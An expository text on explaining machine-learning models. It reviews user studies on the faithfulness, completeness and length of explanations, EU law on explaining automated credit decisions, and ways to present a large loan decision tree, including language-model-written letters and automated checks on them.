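When an accurate model is too large to read, an explanation can leave out parts of it, which makes the explanation less complete, or describe a simpler model that usually gives the same answers, which makes it less faithful. Both can save the reader effort, and a few experiments have tested how they affect understanding.

### A music recommender explained in four ways

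Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied faithfulness and completeness separately. They built a music recommender that worked in two stages. Each participant named five artists, and the program searched about 200,000 Last.fm users for the 15 with the most similar taste and picked 20 more artists they had listened to. Then 100 decision trees voted on which of the artists' songs the participant would like, using features such as tempo and loudness.

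The 17 participants were 19 to 34 years old and had no background in computer science. They listened to up to eight recommended songs with explanations on paper in front of them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it.

The paper varied faithfulness by changing how it explained the choice of song. The most faithful version listed the conditions from four of the 100 trees that had voted. A less faithful version used a single tree trained to imitate the vote, and the least faithful used a tree with only one test. The paper varied completeness by changing how much else people saw. They saw 5, 10 or all 15 of the similar listeners, and the fuller versions also gave the program's certainty. Only the fullest included a flow chart of the whole process.

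The researchers scored each person's understanding by counting correct statements about the recommender, subtracting incorrect ones, and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. They also asked whether learning about the program was worth the effort.

| Faithfulness | Completeness | Understanding | Worth the effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Fairly positive |
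| High | Low | Among the worst scores | Less positive |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the worst scores | Less positive |
| Low | High | Second-best average | Most positive |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanation to overload people and the medium one to work best, but the opposite happened. The comparison between the two high-faithfulness groups is especially useful because both saw the conditions from the real trees. Those who also saw how the rest of the program worked understood it best, while those who didn't were among the worst.

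People who had the faithful song explanations, however, looked at the flow chart only about half as often as people with the one-test tree, and fewer of them understood how the program chose artists. They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as everyone else, an average of 7.0 times per person compared with 3.3. They seem to have concentrated on the hardest page and neglected the others.

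The evidence on effort is less clear. The paper's abstract links mental demand to very low faithfulness, but its discussion reports the greatest burden for people whose explanations were faithful but incomplete. The last column of the table combines people's ratings of benefit with their ratings of demand, effort and frustration, so we can't tell from it which account is right.

People shown the one-test tree thought the explanations were worth reading but did not believe them. They gave the three lowest trust ratings in the experiment, and one complained that the explanations only included loudness, never energy or any other feature. They were right to distrust them, because the real trees used several features. Kulesza and colleagues still suggest that designers whose users won't read a demanding explanation should give up some faithfulness and keep completeness. Rudin would presumably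 object to this for a loan or a prison sentence, where a false reason can do much more harm than in a playlist.

With only four or five people in each group, a single unusual participant could change the pattern. The scoring also gave an advantage to those who saw the real trees, because anyone who described the program as following a single tree lost points, even if that was what the paper showed. It was still a fair way to measure how much an unfaithful explanation misleads people.

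Even the most complete explanation covered only four of the model's 100 trees. The experiment is therefore some evidence for giving people an outline of the whole process along with accurate details of part of it. It does not show that they could have coped with all 100 trees.

### Additive models with a limited load

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to measure how much effort it takes to read an additive model, so that a designer could choose a suitable level of effort. An additive model with a dozen irregular curves can be accurate but tiring to study, whereas a linear model with a few weights is easier to read but usually less accurate.

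Their measure counts what they call visual chunks. Research on graphs suggests that people divide a curve into sections wherever it changes direction. If predicted income rises until the age of 50 and then falls, the curve for age has one turning point and therefore two chunks. Some features have a straight line instead of a curve, and the display can show such a feature either in a graph of its own or as a bar in a shared chart. The total is

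load = chunks in all curves + α × (straight lines in their own graphs) + β × (bars),

where α and β adjust for how long straight lines and bars take to read. A feature that the model leaves out adds nothing.

The training program does not use this total directly. It minimises

squared error + λ × (wiggliness of the curves),

where wiggliness is the integral of the squared second derivative of each curve, added up over all the curves. A straight line has none, and a curve that bends sharply has a lot. Raising λ makes the curves smoother, usually at some cost in accuracy. A separate search drops the features that predict least and replaces the most nearly straight curves with straight lines. It trains a model for each combination it tries, and the designer can then compare their loads and accuracy.

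To set α and β, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as each studied one of 27 displays, knowing they would have to answer questions from memory. A straight line in its own graph added about 1.8 times as much to the logarithm of reading time as one chunk of a curve, and a bar added about 1.2 times as much as a chunk. (The paper gives β as 0.686, but by its own equation this is the ratio of a bar to a straight line.) The curves had roughly 3.4 chunks each, so a typical curve added nearly as much as three bars. Even after accounting for people's age and memory for the display, the counts explained only about a third of the variation, so they only roughly predict how long a particular person will need.

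The main experiment compared three models of house prices in Boston. The paper reports that 398 people passed the screening, but its group sizes add up to only 381. One group saw a linear model with few features, one saw a full additive model, and one saw a model from the search that was about as accurate as the full model but had about the same load as the linear one. After studying the display, people had to redraw parts of it from memory. They then saw it again and worked out how much a given change in a feature would alter the price.

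| Task | Linear model | Load-limited model | Full additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Redrawing from memory | Better | Better | Worst |
| Working out the effect of a change | Largest errors | Smaller errors | Smallest errors |

The load-limited model was as quick to read and as easy to remember as the linear one, and people made better use of it. But they did best with the full model when they could see it. One reason may be that they could read the effect of a change off a curve, whereas with the bars they had to multiply. A designer who wants to reduce the load therefore needs to know whether people will consult the model or have to remember it. Rawshan's participants likewise lost much of the benefit of a decision tree when it disappeared from the screen.

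Other results are harder to interpret. The three groups rated mental effort similarly, with an average of 5.77 out of 7, although their reading times differed. The paper also contradicts itself about which model people found easiest to understand.

Abdul and colleagues chose to test a load-limited model that showed their method at its best, and other datasets may not yield one as good. In simulations on four datasets, their search found low-load models that matched the full model's accuracy for two, but for another, reducing the load lowered accuracy. The participants were also a select group, because nearly four-fifths of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey failed a chart-reading test. The researchers concluded that most lay users may not be able to interpret explanations like these.

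### Deeper trees that people trusted more

In one experiment, people preferred deeper trees. In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) asked 57 psychology students to predict how an AI would classify wines by region from seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity. The AI was a black box, and the researchers told the students that it was nearly perfect. Some students had a decision tree of depth one, two or three that approximated the AI, and a control group had no tree. The students classified 60 wines with feedback and then another 60 without it. Those who had a tree did a final round without the tree or feedback.

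Students with deeper trees rated the AI's behaviour as easier to understand and trusted both the tree and the AI more. Trust in the tree was similar at depths one and two and clearly higher at depth three. Students with a tree of depth one or two tended to trust the AI less than those with no tree, but with about 14 people per group, this difference could be due to chance.

These results are compatible with the evidence that large trees are hard to understand, because the largest tree here had at most eight leaves. The largest in Piltaver's experiment had 11, and people did not find it difficult. A student who moved from a tree of depth one to a tree of depth three got a more accurate account of the AI and had to follow at most two more tests per wine. Someone who moved from depth three to depth ten could face over a thousand more leaves. Zhang and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink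 or reverse in deeper trees, because each further test takes effort and adds another chance of a mistake.

Even at depth three, students took roughly three times as long to classify a wine as they did at depth one. The deeper tree made them feel that they understood the AI better, but they were no more accurate at predicting it. All three groups with trees did much better than the control group and about as well as each other, possibly because they were already close to the highest possible score.

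Students may have trusted the deeper trees more because those trees were also more faithful to the AI. They may also have noticed that a tree with one test couldn't fully explain an AI that had seven measurements. Zhang and colleagues raise another possibility, that people who work hard at using a tree persuade themselves that it deserves their trust.

### When short explanations are less convincing

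Other research also suggests that people don't always prefer the shortest explanation. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models* (Johannes Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim, 2020) studied plausibility, meaning how likely someone is to accept a rule as the explanation of a prediction. In about 3,000 judgments collected online, people showed no strong preference for shorter rules, and in some subject areas they weakly preferred longer ones.

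A longer rule can deserve this preference. If a bank refuses an applicant and gives only her town as the reason, she may reasonably suspect that something is missing. Adding that her debts are high and her income is low makes the refusal easier to accept and gives her more to check. But extra conditions can also persuade people without adding evidence. Fürnkranz and his co-authors relate their results to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a shorter one that covers all the same cases and more. A bank could exploit this by padding its explanations with conditions that make no difference to the decision.

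People may learn little from a very short model, even when it is accurate. For example, a tree with a single test, on smell, correctly classifies 98.5% of the 8,124 records in a mushroom dataset that researchers often use to test learning programs. The tree predicts that a mushroom is edible if it smells of almond or anise or has no smell, and poisonous otherwise.

This tree makes 120 mistakes, and in all of them it classifies an odourless poisonous mushroom as edible, so it isn't safe to use for picking mushrooms. Someone who knew only its overall accuracy could easily miss this. A longer rule with a few more tests for odourless mushrooms would be much more useful to mushroom pickers, even though it could improve accuracy by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

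### Reading too much into a partial explanation

An explanation can be true and still mislead people if it leaves something out and they fill the gap with a guess. Everyone in the music experiment assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a complete list of the features it could use. One person had read the list several times before asking whether the program considered the lyrics.

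Xuan and colleagues tested this tendency directly in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease. For 99 people the model was a decision tree, and for the other 101 it was a logistic regression. Each person saw four kinds of explanation, in random order and each for a different disease and patient:

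- the model itself, as a diagram of the tree or as an equation with a table of weights;
- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall;
- a map of how one patient's prediction would change with two of the features, if the others stayed the same;
- a contrastive explanation, for example that the patient would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30.

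People then judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how much the model relied on insulin and body mass index, but not whether higher values would raise or lower the risk. Anyone who agreed that higher values would increase the risk had assumed this.

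| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | Whether these two features mattered most |
| Importance of each feature | 68% | Whether a feature raised or lowered the risk |
| Contrastive explanation | 53% | Whether the features it mentioned mattered most |
| The model itself | 50% | The combined effect of features |

People did much worse on statements that they could not judge from the explanation. They noticed the missing information most often with the contrastive explanation, but only 39% did so, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. They did significantly worse with the other three explanations. The map and the bar chart, which people understood best and rated as easiest, were among the explanations they over-interpreted most.

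When shown the bar chart or the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could judge the statement were significantly more confident than people who realized they couldn't. Those who best understood what the explanations showed were no better at noticing what was missing. A technical background helped people understand what an explanation showed but had no significant effect on whether they noticed its gaps.

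People with the decision tree were less likely to notice gaps than people with the logistic regression. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a model that looks easy to understand may be easier to misread. They also report that people tended to assume the feature in the first test was the most important, as many of Bell's participants did.

The questions may have caused some of the errors. People are used to quiz statements being true or false, and "cannot infer" may have seemed like giving up. It was the correct answer to four of the eight questions, but people chose it fewer than two times on average. Some might never have made the false inference in ordinary life, where nobody would have suggested it to them. Even so, designers of short explanations have good reason to check what people conclude from them as well as whether people can repeat them.

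Xuan and colleagues doubt that a list of everything an explanation omits would be practical. They propose instead combining explanations that fill each other's gaps. For example, a chart of feature importance could accompany a contrastive explanation, so people do not have to guess which features matter most. They did not test this, and the music experiment suggests that people given several pages may concentrate on one and neglect the rest.

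### What European law requires

Lenders in the European Union are not free to decide how much to explain, because the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22).

The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving the customer meaningful information about the assessment, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. When the customer tried to enforce this decision, the administrative court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

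According to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must receive a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The description must let the customer understand which of their personal data the company used and how, so that they can understand the decision and challenge it.

Under the judgment, a company can't meet this requirement just by handing over its algorithm, whether as a complex mathematical formula or as a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A customer who received the formula would have a faithful and complete account of the model, but might still not know why the company had refused them or whether it had made a mistake.

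The same reasoning would probably apply to a decision tree with 1,024 leaves, even though each test is easy to read. The bank's tree has only three tests, so a printed copy with a note on how to follow it might be an adequate explanation. The Court did not set a maximum size, so national courts will have to decide when a model is too complex to hand over as it is.

The ruling also leaves little room for simplification. An explanation like the one-test tree in the music experiment would be short and easy to understand, but it would not describe the procedure the company actually applied. A lender with a very large model therefore needs an explanation that is both short and accurate.

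The Court of Justice of the European Union suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. This is a contrastive explanation, as when the bank tells the applicant it refused that she would have got the loan if her debts had been lower. She could then check the bank's figure for her debts against her own records and dispute it if it was wrong.

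But people may find such explanations harder to understand than they seem. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, only 53% of people correctly judged what the contrastive explanation told them, and they were less satisfied with its level of detail than with that of any other explanation. A contrastive explanation may also contain too little information to meet the Court's main requirement, because it includes only the data that would have changed the result. The applicant would learn that her debts mattered but not that the bank had also considered her payment record and income.

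Companies sometimes refuse to explain a model because it is a trade secret. The Court ruled that such a company must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

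## Ways of presenting a large transparent model

The bank from the earlier examples could present a large tree in several ways. Suppose it replaces its tree of three tests with one of depth ten and 400 leaves. Ana, a new applicant, asks for $10,500, and her answers lead to a refusal after ten tests:

| Test | Ana's answer |
|---|---|
| Loan above $10,000? | Yes ($10,500) |
| Missed a payment in the past year? | No |
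| Income above $40,000? | No ($30,000) |
| Debts above $5,000? | Yes ($8,000) |
| Under 25? | No (34) |
| Income above $25,000? | Yes |
| More than two years in the current job? | No (one year) |
| Debts above $12,000? | No |
| Owns a home? | No |
| Savings above $5,000? | No ($2,000) |

Income and debts each appear twice on the path, so it uses eight features. A presentation that suits one person may be useless to another. Ana wants to know why the bank refused her and whether she can do anything about it. The loan officer has to decide whether to overrule the tree's decision, and an auditor wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general.

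### Highlighting one path

The bank could print the whole tree and colour Ana's path. She and the loan officer could then check the ten answers against her records, and would notice if someone had typed $2,000 for her savings instead of $20,000. But they couldn't tell which of the ten answers made a difference to the decision. The auditor would learn about one leaf out of 400, and the page would also contain 788 tests and leaves off Ana's path.

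Lay people seem to want the relevant branch highlighted. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 people around Vancouver with no technical knowledge of AI and showed them paper mock-ups of explanations for four AI systems, including one that estimates house prices and one that predicts diabetes risk. The mock-up of a decision tree had only two features and two layers, but several people still found it confusing or said it contained too much information. Others called it the most logical explanation. Many looked for the branch that applied to their own house, and one asked the designers to mark it. Another suggested showing only the main branches at first.

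These are opinions about mock-ups, so they don't show that a coloured path helps anyone read a tree correctly. A harder test is whether people reject a highlighted path when it is wrong. In the study reported in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), a digital assistant made suggestions and sometimes explained them with a highlighted path. Some paths included an irrelevant feature, rush-hour traffic, and participants were supposed to ignore those suggestions.

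A few participants said it was easier to memorize all the correct explanations than to learn to spot a bad one, especially when the explanations were in words. The researchers therefore increased the number of possible wordings from 6 to 47 and made the tree slightly larger. A loan officer who sees the same few paths every day might also start to recognize them without reading them.

### Drawing the tree

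Piltaver and colleagues also studied how a tree's appearance affects readers by showing 52 people pairs of trees side by side and asking which was easier to understand. Ratings ran from −3 to 3, where 3 meant the second tree was much easier and 0 meant no difference.

| Comparison | Average preference for the first option |
|---|---|
| Diagram over plain text | 2.31 |
| Meaningful names over meaningless ones | 1.54 |
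| Diagram with colours and pie charts over a plainer diagram | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left over a random order | 0.56 |

For comparison, people preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten by 1.92, so a proper diagram mattered more to them than six fewer leaves, and meaningful names mattered almost as much.

The pie charts show how the training cases at each point divide among the classes. In the bank's tree, the loan officer could see from them that nearly half of the past applicants at a leaf where the tree refuses loans had repaid theirs, which would be a good reason to review the case. When the researchers compared the same diagram with and without the charts, people preferred the charts, but by less than 1.1. Three students and one IT specialist preferred the diagram without them, perhaps because they found the colours confusing.

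Layout mattered least. Almost half of the participants saw no difference, 42% preferred the ordered layout, and fewer than 10% preferred the random one. Piltaver and colleagues suspect that layout matters more in larger trees.

The ratings are limited evidence because each comparison rests on a single question about small trees, and nobody measured whether the preferred display made people faster or more accurate. The participants had also just answered many questions about trees in the style that won, which the researchers acknowledge may have biased them.

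Diagrams can also lose their advantage when they contain too much text. In *Graphionale* (2026), people who looked at diagrams of a language model's reasoning complained that reading many of the boxes felt like reading the text again. When a diagram was overloaded, they preferred structured text, and suggested replacing full sentences with keywords. These diagrams were not decision trees, but a diagram of a tree with 400 leaves could easily become overloaded too.

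### Shortening the path

The bank could instead remove the conditions that made no difference and give Ana a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose a program finds that four of the eight features are enough. The bank would then have refused anyone who

- asked for more than $10,000,
- earned more than $25,000 but no more than $40,000,
- owed more than $5,000 but no more than $12,000, and
- had savings of $5,000 or less.

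The shorter statement omits Ana's payment record, age, job and housing. Each was a yes-or-no question, so the statement covers 16 combinations of answers where the path covered one. A loan officer can reuse it for other applicants. The auditor learns that age makes no difference within this group, although the path includes a test on age.

The statement also shows Ana which records are worth checking. A mistake about how long she has been in her job cannot have caused the refusal, because the bank would have refused her whatever that entry was. Correcting one of the other four entries might help, but she can't tell from the statement which corrections would work. If the bank had her income wrong, for example, the correct figure could lead to another refusing leaf.

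There is little evidence on whether people understand shortened explanations better. Kopec liked the shortest of Shapiro's chess commentaries best, but participants in Fürnkranz's experiments showed no strong preference for shorter rules.

### Finding a route to approval

Ana needs a contrastive explanation to find out what she could change. Sokol and Vogt note that a program can read one from a neighbouring leaf. Suppose the leaf next to Ana's, on the other side of the savings test, predicts approval. The bank could tell her that it would have approved the loan if her savings had been above $5,000. She has $2,000, so she would need to save over $3,000 more.

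The leaf next to Ana's doesn't necessarily require the smallest change to her application. Suppose applicants who ask for $10,000 or less but otherwise match Ana also reach an approval leaf. That leaf is on the other side of the first test, so it could be at the opposite edge of the diagram, but Ana could reach it by borrowing $500 less.

To find the smallest change, a program has to check every leaf that predicts approval:

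1. List the tests on the path to that leaf that Ana does not currently satisfy.
2. Work out how far each value would have to move.
3. Discard the leaf if the change is impossible, such as becoming younger.
4. Rank the remaining leaves by the total size of the change.

Ranking the changes by size requires a common scale. Someone has to decide how borrowing $500 less compares with staying in a job for another year, and a different scale may make a different change the smallest. Features can also affect one another in real life. If Ana used her savings to pay off some of her debts, her savings would fall.

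Ana might be able to find a change by hand if the tree were small. Piltaver's participants usually answered such questions correctly, but 400 leaves would be a lot to search. Jin's participants liked being told what to change when they wanted to raise the value of a house. They asked for changes within their control and budget, and for several suggestions to choose from. But some didn't understand the example they saw, and mistook the features it highlighted for the most important ones.

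The loan officer could use the same explanation to offer Ana a loan of $10,000. An auditor would learn more by generating explanations for many applicants. If changing only an applicant's age often turned a refusal into an approval, the auditor would have a reason to investigate.

### Tables and rules

A table can present all 400 leaves without a diagram. Each path becomes a row, each feature has a column, and a cell is empty if the path never tests that feature. Repeated tests of the same feature merge into a range, so Ana's row has eight entries. Each applicant matches exactly one row.

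The auditor benefits most from this, because she can filter the spreadsheet for applicants under 25 who have missed a payment and see which of them the bank would approve. In a diagram, she would have to find the matching leaves in different branches. She could also replace each row with a shortened version. Several rows might then apply to the same person, but their predictions could never conflict, because the conditions in each row would still guarantee the tree's prediction.

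Tables did well in the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, but Jin and colleagues stopped showing rules as a table after their first five interviews because people found it hard to interpret.

Jin's participants were more positive about rules written as sentences, which they found precise and similar to how a person would explain a decision. They also thought the rules would be easier than a tree to explain to their families. These advantages quickly disappeared as the rules got longer, but one participant complained that a very short rule describing a bird could apply to many other birds. Some people also thought the rules were instructions that humans had given to the AI. A bank customer who made that mistake might argue with the loan officer about a policy that nobody at the bank had chosen, because a program had learned the rule from past loans.

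### Splitting the tree into named parts

The bank could also cut the tree into smaller trees. One piece could cover the first three levels of tests, up to 8 pieces the next three, and up to 64 pieces the remaining four, for a total of up to 73. None would have more than 16 leaves, which is about the size of the largest tree that Bastani's students read. Ana would need only three pieces, one from each group of levels.

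Useful names for these pieces are hard to find. The second piece on Ana's path might be called "large loan, no missed payments, income up to $40,000". That name describes the applicants who reach the piece, but not what the piece determines. Shapiro's chess trees had more useful names, which were phrased as questions, such as whether Black has a good delayed skewer. A bank could build a model with parts such as "Can she afford the repayments?", but it would have to learn a new tree for each question, and the new model might not make the same decisions as the old one. Names also slow down newcomers such as Ana, who have to look up what they mean, as people did in the experiments with imaginary aliens.

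Splitting the tree into pieces helps an auditor studying one group of applicants. Sokol and Vogt note that a reader can ignore most of a large tree when investigating one region of it. But the auditor would still have to consider all 73 pieces to answer a question about the whole policy, such as whether a higher income ever hurts an applicant.

### Detail on request and in increments

A screen can show a large model in stages. Ana's first screen could say that the bank would have approved her with savings above $5,000, or with a loan of $10,000 or less. One click could show the four conditions behind the refusal, another the full path, and a third the branches around it. Springer and Whittaker call this progressive disclosure. The loan officer's screen could open at the path, and the auditor's at the top of the tree.

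Some of Jin's participants proposed the same thing. One wanted to start with a tree of two features and click on a branch to get a narrower range of house prices. Another wanted to hide the tree behind an icon labelled "process". But a third, talking about a different kind of explanation, doubted that everyone would click. The first screen therefore has to be accurate by itself, because it may be the only one Ana reads.

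Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, wanted people to build up knowledge gradually, as physics students learn Newton's laws before relativity. Their method explains a black box's predictions of house prices with a simple formula for typical houses, then adds corrections for unusual ones. For example, each bathroom might add $17,000 to the price of a typical house, with a correction that adds a further $51,000 per bathroom for larger houses.

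The method keeps as many corrections as possible at zero. If a formula has five numbers, a reader must learn ten to know separate formulas for typical and large houses. If only two of the numbers differ, a reader who knows the first formula has two more to learn. Bo and colleagues report that reusing the first formula in this way makes explanations easier to remember.

They worked with linear formulas, but the bank could try something similar with its trees. Its old tree of three tests could serve as the starting point if it still gave the right answer for most applicants. It would refuse Ana too, because of her income and debts. The bank would then add exceptions, for example that people with moderate debts can get a loan if they have enough savings. Until readers reached the exceptions, they would have only an approximation of the policy, and the bank would have to tell them so. For an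 applicant covered by an exception, the old tree would be a false explanation.

### Trees with an exit at every level

A decision tree that is a single chain of tests stays small even at depth ten. Psychologists call this a fast-and-frugal tree. One answer to each test leads straight to a decision and the other leads to the next test, except at the last test, where both answers lead to a decision.

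In 1997, Green and Mehr published a well-known example for patients who might have serious heart trouble. A patient with a particular change in the heart trace goes straight to the coronary care unit. Otherwise, a patient whose main complaint is not chest pain gets a regular bed. Anyone left goes to coronary care if they have at least one of five other risk factors, and to a regular bed if they have none.

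In *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018) used a program that learns trees like this to predict which parts of a piece of software contain defects. At each level, the program chooses a test and sends one group of cases to an exit. Each exit can predict either "defective" or "not defective", so a tree with four tests has 16 possible patterns of exits, and one with ten would have 1,024. The program builds a tree for each pattern and keeps the one that does best on the training data.

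The pattern of exits affects which mistakes a tree tends to make. If every exit but the last leads to a refusal, a bank approves only people who pass every test. If those exits lead to approval instead, it refuses only people who fail every test.

Trees with four tests predicted defects in ten Java systems better than the leading methods did. Chen and colleagues argue that people can understand these trees because experts store knowledge as many small rules. However, their experiments measured the trees' predictions and did not test how well people understood the trees.

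An auditor could read all eleven leaves of a ten-test tree in a few minutes. But the tree would be a new model, and some applicants would get a different decision from it. Ana could also misread a single line of the tree because, as in a rule list, each line applies only to people who got past the earlier ones.

### Putting a path into words

A language model could turn Ana's path into a letter. It might write that the bank refused her because her savings are low for a loan of this size, and because her short time in her job makes her income uncertain. Her tree tests savings and time in the job, but it contains nothing about uncertain income. The language model would have added that reason from what it learned about lending. The letter would also be wrong to give her short time in the job as a cause, because the bank would have refused her even if she had been there longer.

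When a language model writes the letter explaining a transparent tree's decision, the letter is a post-hoc explanation and can be unfaithful to the tree. The language model can leave out a condition, reverse a "no" or invent a reason. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) warns that a language model will produce fluent text whether or not it is true.

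In *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, Ziems et al. (2023) used language models to explain decision trees that detect attacks on computer networks. They tested readers with quiz questions written from fixed templates rather than by a language model. They report that the explanations improved people's understanding of where the tree separates safe traffic from dangerous traffic.

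Ziems et al. also wanted the language model to add background knowledge about why a feature might matter. This could help a reader understand an unfamiliar test, but it is also how "uncertain income" could get into Ana's letter. The letter should therefore keep general knowledge about lending separate from the conditions the bank applied.

One precaution is to limit the language model to wording the explanation. MIT News describes EXPLINGO, a system in which a language model only rewords an explanation that SHAP has produced, which leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes. In Ana's case, an ordinary program could find the four conditions and the two routes to approval, and the language model would only write the sentences.

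*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) approximates a black box with a decision tree, extracts the path for one case, and has a language model describe that path. Errors can come from the tree, which may not match the black box, or from the language model's description.

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, measured how often a language model's explanation disagrees with its decision. They trained five fairly small models to imitate a made-up tree for mortgage decisions, and to give both a decision and an explanation in sentences. When the models produced the two separately, the explanation led to a different decision in about 12% to 18% of cases. When the models first wrote down the result of each test in a short code and used that record to produce both, the decision and the explanation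 always agreed.

Agreement does not prove that either is correct, because an error in the code would affect both. An explanation can also be correct when the decision is wrong. In a second task, the models imitated a linear model without writing anything down first. At least 99% of their explanations reached the right answer, but their separate decisions were often wrong and matched the explanations only 47% to 63% of the time. When the two differed, someone who read only the explanation would have understood the linear model but been misled about the decision.

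In these experiments the language models made the decisions themselves, so mistakes may be rarer when a program supplies the path. Following a tree is itself a source of errors. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) had language models guide users through fault trees, which engineers use to trace a malfunction to its cause. The models sometimes left a branch too early, and they almost never detected that they had taken a wrong path. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available.

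Newer models may follow long paths more accurately. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked language models to predict the output of short computer programs. Accuracy generally fell as a program's path included more decisions, dropping significantly by the third, but Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not fall. An ordinary program can still follow Ana's ten tests without mistakes, so a bank has no reason to use a language model for this.

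The bank can also check the letter automatically before sending it. *VERITYGATE* (2026) does this for a system that recommends credit cards, where an optimization program chooses the cards and a language model explains the choice. For each claim, it checks that evidence exists, that the names and numbers match, and that the claim follows the rules for its type. A check like this could catch a wrong cut-off in Ana's letter and reject "uncertain income" because nothing in the path supports it.

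Asking which letter reads better is no substitute. In *VERITYGATE*, a leading language model comparing pairs of explanations chose the one shown first 83% of the time and never declared a tie.

An auditor may also want to know what changed when the bank replaced its tree. *VERBA* (2025) uses a language model to describe the differences between two models, including pairs of decision trees, and scores the description by how well it helps predict the models' outputs. The language model is given only a sample of the two models' behaviour, so it could miss a difference that affects few people.

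### Testing a presentation

A bank can compare presentations like these before using them on customers. A short procedure has four steps.

1. **Choose the reader's task.** Applicants could look for a mistake in their records or choose a realistic change. Loan officers could decide whether to overrule a prediction, and auditors could answer a question about a whole group, such as applicants under 25. The people in the test should be the kind who will use the presentation.

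2. **Include cases where the model is wrong.** The bank can use past loans whose outcomes it knows, or put an error into a record, such as a missing zero in Ana's savings. The wrong cases should be scattered among the others and varied enough that nobody can memorize them. Some questions should have no answer in the presentation, to see whether readers notice.

3. **Measure simulation and error-catching as well as satisfaction.** Readers can predict the tree's decision for new applicants, first with the presentation in front of them and then without it if the job requires them to remember it. Kondyli (2024), in *Interpretable Decision Trees*, recorded accuracy and time as well as people's confidence and their ratings of how clear the path was. The scores should stay separate, because the people who were best at simulating the apartment model were no better at catching its mistakes, and sometimes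 worse. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a language model in place of human readers to test simulation. This is a cheap way to find bad explanations early, but a language model may find different things difficult.

4. **Compare with a black box.** One group should see the tree's predictions with the presentation, and another should see the same predictions with no explanation. If the first group makes no better decisions, the presentation has not helped with that task, however much people like it. A third group could use a real black box with a post-hoc explanation, which would show whether the bank gains anything by using a tree at all.

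The groups have to be large enough to detect a modest improvement, which those in the bike-rental experiment were not.
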